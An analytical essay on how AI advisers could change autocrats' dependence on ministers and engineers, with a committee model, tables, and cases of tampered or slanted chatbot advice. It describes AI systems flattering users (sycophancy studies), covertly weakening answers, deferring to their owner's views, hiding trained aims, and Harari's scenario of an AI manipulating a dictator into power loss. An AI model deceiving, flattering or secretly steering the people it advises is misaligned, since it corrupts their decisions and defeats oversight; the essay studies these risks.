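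When many technical workers began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, the government tried to keep them by offering deferments from conscription, tax exemptions for their firms and subsidised mortgages. Gunitsky reads this as evidence that such people are hard to replace. But in Meng and colleagues' terms, these benefits are spoils and not a share of power. The workers' main leverage is their ability to emigrate, which they have only as long as the border is open.

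In the model, engineers reduce what a ruler gains from automation. Suppose that at $\lambda=0.5$ AI takes over half of the allies' work. If the ruler fully controls the AI, his power rises to 0.65 and he stops sharing. If engineers can withhold half of that gain, his power rises only to 0.575 and he still has to share, but some of the spoils go to engineers instead of generals. A small technical team may act together more easily than a large cabinet, but it is also easier to watch and bribe, and it has no troops.

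Many autocrats will also depend on engineers abroad. Gunitsky points out that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Foreign suppliers can therefore restrain a ruler, but they will do it for their own government's reasons. Rulers have accepted such risks before. Byzantine emperors used the foreign Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. These rulers wanted foreign soldiers because they had fewer ties to local rivals, and foreign AI companies might appeal to a ruler for the same reason.

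The engineers would keep their power only as long as the systems needed them. Gunitsky thinks the systems will need them for the foreseeable future, but he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI would soon run itself.

### A ruler who trusts only the machine

The historian Yuval Noah Harari doubts that the ruler would be in charge if AI did learn to run itself. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that dictatorships are more exposed than democracies to a takeover by AI. Taking control of a democracy means getting past courts, legislatures, parties and a free press, while in a dictatorship it may be enough to manipulate one suspicious ruler.

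Harari's historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who moved to the island of Capri while Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, controlled much of the information that reached him. Tiberius still held supreme power, but Sejanus could steer how he used it. Harari then imagines a security system that wakes a dictator at night with a warning that his defence minister is about to kill him and a request for permission to strike first. If the dictator agrees, the system has determined whom he kills, and if he refuses, he will die if the warning is right. He can't check the warning with the minister, or with anyone else if he has already replaced his other sources.

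A ruler can threaten a lying intelligence chief with jail, but no one has found an equivalent threat for software. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes that authoritarian states will become less secure in the long run because they cannot motivate or punish autonomous AI agents that might break the law or undermine the regime. It adds that the same technology could leave these states with large numbers of redundant and angry citizens.

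Harari gives rulers a reason to keep human allies who can contradict AI. But this protects the allies only if the ruler sees the danger in time. Forethought's argument does not depend on AI staying under control. Forethought allows that a leader might seize power with AI systems that later seize it from him, but his allies would already have lost their power by then. A paranoid ruler may also trust AI more than his ministers because it has no family, faction or army.

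Collective leadership may offer some defence, since an AI system would have to mislead several people who could compare the advice they receive. The defence fails if they all rely on the same system, as the UAE's ministers may come to do.

### What AI has replaced so far

AI has made the most progress in watching people and sorting the resulting data. According to the investigative news site The Insider, Chinese agencies used to gather more video and text than they could analyse, but neural networks can now process it in real time. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, adds that police officers increasingly work in command centres, where they watch data that AI has filtered. Weber also reports that language models are taking over from the officers who used these data to direct units on the street. AI is therefore replacing some officials, but not the officers who make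 arrests. Weber still describes the present system as corrupt, costly and dependent on much human effort. The party's plan to staff it with AI, working through drones, driverless vehicles and humanoid robots, remains a goal.

Governments also monitor their own officials, but officials can resist. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the people it monitored. This is good evidence that bureaucrats could defeat such a system then, but weaker evidence that they could now, because AI has improved greatly and Xi has become much harder to resist.

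Announcements about AI in administration have gone further than the known results. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT says that some of its presenters are not real people, and likes the fact that the police will never search their homes. Such presenters also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she interrupted the news on Russian television with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital development minister estimated in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The UAE plans to use AI agents in half of its government operations, but a ministry can use agents without dismissing anyone. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, reject the idea that advanced AI will lead to a bureaucracy without people.

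No autocrat yet appears to have an automated army that could put down a mutiny without human soldiers. Hidden loyalties that survive a serious audit are also still a forecast, although Forethought notes that researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims in experiments. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three of its dangers depended on AI far beyond what existed then. AI has advanced a great deal since, mostly in work done at a computer, so the AI strategist is now much closer than the automated army. Few autocrats would have exclusive access to such a strategist, however, because most have to rent their best systems from abroad.

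Rulers can also free themselves from their allies without AI. Xi did it mainly through corruption investigators, new committees and control over appointments. AI may be more important for keeping a ruler like him in that position than for getting him there.

The order in which these technologies arrive matters for advisers. Because surveillance has come first, allies may keep the power to remove a ruler for some years but find it harder to use. How much harder is unknown. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker 2026) presents a model of coups that can separate whether a coup is feasible from whether people want one, and can simulate changes in what plotters know. Researchers could in principle use it to estimate how much harder AI surveillance makes it to remove a ruler, but modern AI surveillance of elites is probably too recent and too secret to have produced the necessary data.

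## Whether elites would defend an AI adviser or capture it

A hypothetical leader governs with a committee of seven ministers, any five of whom could together remove him. All eight use the same AI adviser, which has just forecast that the harvest will fall a fifth short of the plan. The leader announced the plan and the agriculture minister promised to meet it, so at least those two would prefer a different forecast.

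The members of this hypothetical committee can still restrain their leader, though they may one day lose that power because of AI. They could use the power to defend the AI adviser, or they could try to control the adviser themselves.

### Four places to alter the advice

| What someone changes | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new line tells the adviser to treat the agriculture ministry's figures as final | Anyone who can read the instructions |
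| Permitted sources | An audit of the grain stores disappears from the approved set | Someone who knows that the audit exists |
| Further training | Engineers retrain the model on optimistic reports | Someone who kept the old version and puts the same questions to both |
| Who sees the output | The leader gets the full forecast and the members get a summary | Members who compare their copy with the leader's |

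An AI adviser's instructions are probably the easiest part of it to change, because they are ordinary text that the model reads before each question. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its chatbot Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Users found the line because xAI let anyone read Grok's instructions, and the company then removed the line.

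At 3:15 on a Wednesday morning in May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began telling people who had asked about baseball or the name of a streaming service about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk held strong views. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Nearly two days after the change, xAI called it an "unauthorized modification" by an employee who had bypassed the company's review process, Newsday (2025) reported. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review.

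The public knows about who made the change only from xAI. But by the company's own account, one insider could alter a system that a very large number of people used, despite a review process. Users exposed the change within hours, largely because it was clumsy. Golbeck thought that whoever made it had blundered, causing the answer to appear far more often than intended. If the change had affected only Grok's answers about South Africa, users would have needed much longer to be sure that something was wrong.

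An AI adviser to a closed committee may have only eight users, and its instructions are not published. The members mostly ask about their own ministries, and they would have trouble telling a falsified grain forecast from a genuine one.

In a later case, altered answers were rare. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, that gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. At that rate, a committee that asked a hundred questions a day would get an altered answer about once a month, and would have no reason to single it out. Outsiders learned of the restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Critics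 found the paragraph within hours, and the company apologised and made the limits visible. A committee could not expect the same disclosure from somebody who tampered with a ruler's adviser.

The committee would therefore have to rely on people who know something the adviser's reports leave out. The engineers who run the system could tell a committee member that it had been changed, at some risk to themselves. A transport minister might notice that the railways had carried far less grain than the forecast implied.

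### Why members might defend the adviser

The members have good reasons to keep the adviser honest. They need to check the leader's claims about money, as in Boix and Svolik's model, and they need to check on one another. If the agriculture minister hides a bad harvest, the finance minister will have to pay for imports at short notice and the interior minister will have to deal with the bread queues. Each member might want to hide his own ministry's failures, but failures hidden by any of his six colleagues could hurt him.

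An AI adviser is also easier to check than an economist, because its earlier version can be kept and questioned again. A committee could keep a dated copy of the model, its instructions and its sources, and put the same hundred questions to the old and new versions after every change, though a regime that rents its model from abroad may not be able to do this. A member could run the test alone, without needing a colleague he trusts. If each of the seven members has only a 20 percent chance of noticing a particular change, and they look independently, the chance that at least one notices is 79 percent.

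Elites have one less reason to defend an AI adviser than a human one. Ministers who see an economist go to jail may fear that they will be next. Adding a line to an AI's instructions doesn't raise that fear, so they will probably defend the AI only for its information.

### Why they might stay silent

Several members must object to stop tampering, even though one is enough to notice it. Suppose that the leader has altered the adviser and will restore it if at least five of the seven members object, because five could remove him. Honest advice is worth 10 to each member, including those who keep quiet. A member who objects loses 3, whether or not the objection works, because the leader will remember it. These numbers are made up for illustration.

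The group clearly gains if five members speak, since together they pay 15 and all seven receive 70 between them. But each member has to ask what difference his own objection would make. If three or fewer of the other six speak, he fails with them. If five or six speak, they succeed without him. He changes the result only if exactly four of the others speak. When each of the others speaks with probability $p$, independently, his expected gain from speaking is

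$$10\times 15\,p^4(1-p)^2,$$

where 15 is the number of ways to choose four people out of six.

| Chance that each of the others speaks | Chance that exactly four do | Expected gain | Cost | Does speaking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.3 | 3 | No |
| 0.7 | 32% | 3.2 | 3 | Yes, barely |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.0 | 3 | No |

If the member thinks each colleague has a 0.5 chance of speaking, he stays silent because he would probably end up on the losing side. At 0.9 he stays silent because his colleagues have an 89 percent chance of succeeding without him, which is the free-rider problem from earlier cases. Speaking is worthwhile only if he puts each colleague's chance between about 0.58 and 0.75, and even at the best point in that range his net gain is less than 0.3. If the cost were 3.3 instead of 3, speaking would never be worthwhile.

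The example is harsh because the members have to guess who else will speak. If five of them knew that exactly those five would speak, each would accept a loss of 3 to gain 10, and none would want to drop out. If a scheduled vote reduced the loss from objecting from 3 to 1, speaking would be worthwhile whenever the others' chance of speaking was between about 0.36 and 0.90. The calculation also ignores the order in which people speak. A respected member who objects first can persuade the rest that four more will follow, and the leader can use the order to his own advantage by asking his closest follower to speak first.

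### The case for capture

Some members will want more than silence from the adviser. The agriculture minister would gain most from one that overlooked his missing grain and scrutinized everybody else's accounts. Joseon's factions wanted much the same from the king's official critics and competed to appoint them. An AI adviser may be more tempting to capture, because one well-placed engineer can affect every report on every subject, while a Joseon faction had to place its critics one at a time.

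A captured AI could also carry more authority than a captured official. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding what to give. They rated the chatbots as more rational, convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, even though they also rated them as more sycophantic. Neither kind of adviser changed how much people donated, which suggests that a minister who controlled the AI might win his colleagues' respect for its reports more easily than their votes. The AI might have more influence on ministers' decisions, though, because they need someone else's figures to decide how much grain to import, whereas people can decide what to give to charity from their own values.

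The possibility of capture gives the leader a reason to distrust honest advice. Suppose he starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a rival controls the adviser. A captured adviser would always report that his plans were failing, while an honest one would report it only when it was true, say one time in five. After one such report he should put the chance of capture at 36 percent, and after a second, on an unrelated plan, at 74 percent. In a bad year, an honest adviser will therefore seem increasingly likely to be under a rival's control, and a minister who defends it will look like that rival. The leader can avoid this mistake only by checking some of the reports against evidence that the possible captors don't control, such as satellite pictures of the fields.

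An elected government recently acted on a similar fear. In February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give way over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute concerned military operations, not advice to a ruler, but a suspicious autocrat could readily use the government's argument. In a court filing, the government called AI systems "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Anthropic might alter its model's behaviour before or during a war if it felt someone had crossed its red lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

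Anthropic answered that it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the Pentagon could test them first, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This is reassuring if the fear is that someone will shut the models down in wartime, but less so if the fear is that the maker has built something into them beforehand, because testers find only what they think to look for. One of the appeal judges said at the hearing, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

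The courts disagreed about how reasonable the fear was. In August a district judge, Rita Lin, found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" and concluded that the government wanted to punish the company for criticising it. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation two to one, holding that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

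Both sides treated openness as important. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the government's lawyer had said the worry was about secret manipulation "instead of merely raising concerns and pushing back". An adviser that openly disagrees with the leader should therefore arouse less suspicion than one whose answers change without explanation. But Anthropic had been open about its limits and still lost in the appeals court. It could at least put its case to judges who did not owe their posts to the defence secretary, whereas in the committee, the leader who suspects sabotage also decides whether his suspicion is reasonable.

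### Agreeing to leave subjects out

Coalition members would defend an AI adviser or try to capture it only if they disagreed about what it should report, but they may all prefer that it report less.

Suppose each member of a seven-man committee runs a ministry. He gains 7 from hiding its failures and loses 2 for every other ministry he no longer gets honest advice about. Four members, a majority, could exempt their own ministries from the adviser's scrutiny. Each would gain 7 and lose 6, while the other three would lose 8 each. If hiding failures were worth more than 12 to each member, all seven could exempt their ministries and be better off than with an honest adviser. Nobody would have captured the adviser, and no member would have a grievance to raise with the others, but people with no seat on the committee would go hungry because nobody reported the harvest.

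Frank advice on some subjects can endanger the whole group. An estimate of how long the leader has to live could start a fight over the succession, and an estimate of how many colonels would obey him could reveal to every member that a coup was possible. The members might exclude these subjects to keep the peace, which is a better motive than hiding their own mistakes. Argentina's junta could argue about taxes for years through its Legislative Advisory Commission, while the commission did not address the killings.

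Such a bargain is hard to keep small because subjects are connected. If officials sold the fertiliser and kept the money, an adviser that is forbidden to discuss corruption can't explain why the harvest failed. It may blame the weather, and the committee will then spend money on irrigation.

The damage also depends on whether the adviser discloses the gap. If a forecast includes a note that provincial debts are off limits, readers know to look elsewhere, but a forecast that omits them without saying so looks complete. Claude Fable 5 had restrictions of both kinds. It passed restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model and showed the user a notice, but its restriction on AI development was hidden. The committee would have reason to prefer hidden restrictions, because every clerk with access could learn from a notice which subjects frightened the leadership.

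### Requiring several members to approve a change

One remedy is to require several members of the leadership to approve any change to the adviser's instructions, sources or training. The software would block any change without that approval. The UAE has announced no such rule for its Cabinet AI Advisor.

Under joint control, members can protect the adviser by staying silent, because anyone who wants a change must find the votes for it. If the rule requires five approvals, any three members can block a change by doing nothing, without accusing the leader of anything. Without joint control, a member who objects to a change must find four others to help him reverse it.

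The best number of approvals depends on what the committee fears most. In the next table, each member decides independently, approving a harmful change with probability 0.3 and a necessary repair, such as removing a forged document from the sources, with probability 0.7. If a dominant leader wants the harmful change, each member approves it with probability 0.9. These figures are again only illustrative.

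| Approvals needed out of seven | Harmful change passes | Necessary repair passes | Harmful change passes under a dominant leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 13% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 65% | 97% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 8% | 48% |

Requiring five approvals looks like a reasonable compromise if the members decide independently. It stops nearly all harmful changes but also blocks about a third of the repairs.

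Collusion undermines this, because members who trade favours don't decide independently. A higher threshold still helps prevent small deals. In the earlier example, four members could profitably exempt their ministries under majority rule. If the rule required five votes and all five members wanted exemptions, each would gain 7 and lose 8, so they would reject the deal. No threshold helps when hiding a failure is worth more than 12 to each member, because then the whole committee will vote for it.

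A deadlocked committee blocks harmful changes to the adviser, but it also blocks updates, so the adviser gets worse as its sources age. The supplier may also withdraw the model. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had to switch to a newer model in the middle of their ratings for that reason. A committee that could not agree on a replacement would lose its adviser altogether. The leader could also wait for a deadlock during an emergency and then ask for the power to make changes alone, which his colleagues might find hard to refuse.

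Joint control offers the least protection against a dominant leader. Requiring all seven approvals cuts his chance of success to about half on each attempt, but he can try again. If he makes four attempts and the members decide independently each time, he has a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A secret ballot would make refusal less risky, but Xi Jinping's replacement of straw polls with interviews suggests that such a leader would get rid of it. He could also leave the shared adviser unchanged but stop reading it, and have another one built for himself, much as Xi built new committees alongside the cabinet.

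The rule also works only if it is enforced. After the first Grok incident, an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said that "the system is working as it should", because users had caught the change. Three months later, somebody got around the review process. A committee would need software that blocks unapproved changes and that its engineers could not override. If all those engineers worked for one minister, he would have more control over the adviser than the other six members combined. Each member could have his own engineer to watch the other engineers, which would be expensive but would make use of the members' distrust of one another.

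Even perfect joint control of the adviser does not stop officials from giving it false data. The agriculture minister can inflate the harvest figures without touching the adviser's instructions, sources or model.

### Advice that bends without tampering

An adviser may also favour its user or owner when nobody has told it to. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked a new version of Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, it searched for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison looked through Grok's instructions and found none telling it to do this (Willison 2025, *Grok*). When he asked which side "one" should support instead, it searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for both.

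Willison guessed that Grok had inferred whose product it was. A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model, having no opinion of its own, had searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and said that a fix to the underlying model was coming (The Decoder, 2025). The planned fix suggests that the behavior came at least partly from training. Soviet officials did something similar when they tried to learn Brezhnev's opinion before giving their own, but they had careers to protect. If the committee's AI adviser began consulting the leader's speeches before forecasting the harvest, there might be no one responsible for the members to find.

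Egorov and Sonin, whose earlier work explains why rulers choose incompetent advisers, model an AI with a related weakness in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026). The AI has more information about the facts than its user, and it aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

Egorov and Sonin find that sophisticated users filter out the predictable tilt in advice but still learn less, because the advice has become less responsive to the facts. A formula much cruder than their model shows a similar effect. Suppose the adviser reports $0.8\theta+0.2w$, where $\theta$ is the true rate of economic growth and $w$ is the rate the user hopes for. If growth is 2 percent and a minister hopes for 5, the adviser reports 2.6. A naive minister believes this, but one who knows the formula can subtract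 the 1 point that comes from his own hopes and divide the rest by 0.8 to get 2. Reports are seldom so exact, however. If vague wording leaves him unsure of the reported figure by half a point, he is unsure of the true rate by more than 0.6 points. If the adviser gives equal weight to facts and hopes, that uncertainty rises to a full point.

They also find that better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, so a ruler who dismisses his economists because he has an AI may get worse advice from the AI as well. Another finding is that the distortion does the most harm when a user's wishes and beliefs conflict. Flattery does less harm to a leader who hopes for a good harvest and expects one than to a leader who hopes for one but suspects the harvest has failed, because an honest forecast might have persuaded the second leader that it had.

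Current models flatter their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Conlon and Schwardmann measured it in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to supporting public policies. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. They also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, though the tendency had not grown since 2024.

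*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. In an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, ten models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average when simply asked "are you sure?" A leader could often change such an adviser's answer by expressing doubt, without threatening it. Exact sycophancy scores deserve some caution, however. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points to evidence that they change substantially when users phrase the same input as a question instead of an assertion, and notes that researchers usually have another AI do the scoring without checking whether people would agree with it.

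In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the flattering chatbot still helped. It closed about a fifth of the gap between people who had started out leaning in opposite directions, although 82 percent of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen. On questions with a correct answer, participants also became more accurate. They seem to have learned from the facts in the conversation and discounted the flattery they expected, as the sophisticated users in Egorov and Sonin's model do.

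This is evidence against the fear that flattery makes AI advice worthless, but it may not apply to the committee. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the share of its arguments that supported the user rose from 62 to 77 percent, and the benefit almost disappeared. Companies have so far had little reason to make chatbots that flattering, since participants liked the more flattering version slightly less. But a ruler's AI adviser does not have to please a large public, and the officials who commission it have their own reasons to make sure it never annoys him. After years of hearing everyone else agree with him, he may not discount what a machine tells him.

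The sources available to an AI adviser can also skew its advice, even when it doesn't flatter and no one has tampered with it. During Japan's 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles and asked how each voter should vote. All five steered voters with left-leaning views towards the Communist Party. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* attributes this partly to many news organisations blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies, while some campaign websites allow them full access and the models treat campaign material as neutral information. An autocracy that has closed its independent newspapers has created the same imbalance on a larger scale. Even an honest adviser that read every permitted source there could still get most of its information about the harvest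 from the agriculture ministry.

A committee has one advantage over a lone ruler in detecting tilt. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can work out how far an AI's advice follows the facts by varying a user's stated wishes and prior beliefs separately, even when they cannot change the facts. *AI Pandering* (2026) uses a related design, in which AI-generated characters with different politics question ChatGPT and Grok to test whether the answers give different accounts of the world. Seven ministers with different hopes could run a rough version by asking the adviser the same question and comparing the answers. In the crude formula above, a minister who hopes for 5 percent growth hears 2.6 and one who hopes for 1 percent hears 1.8, and from the difference they can tell how much the answer depends on who is asking.

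The comparison works only if each member questions the adviser separately. If everyone receives the same report written for the leader, every copy will favour what he hopes is true. The members would also have to show one another their questions, and a minister who has asked about the leader's health will not want to.
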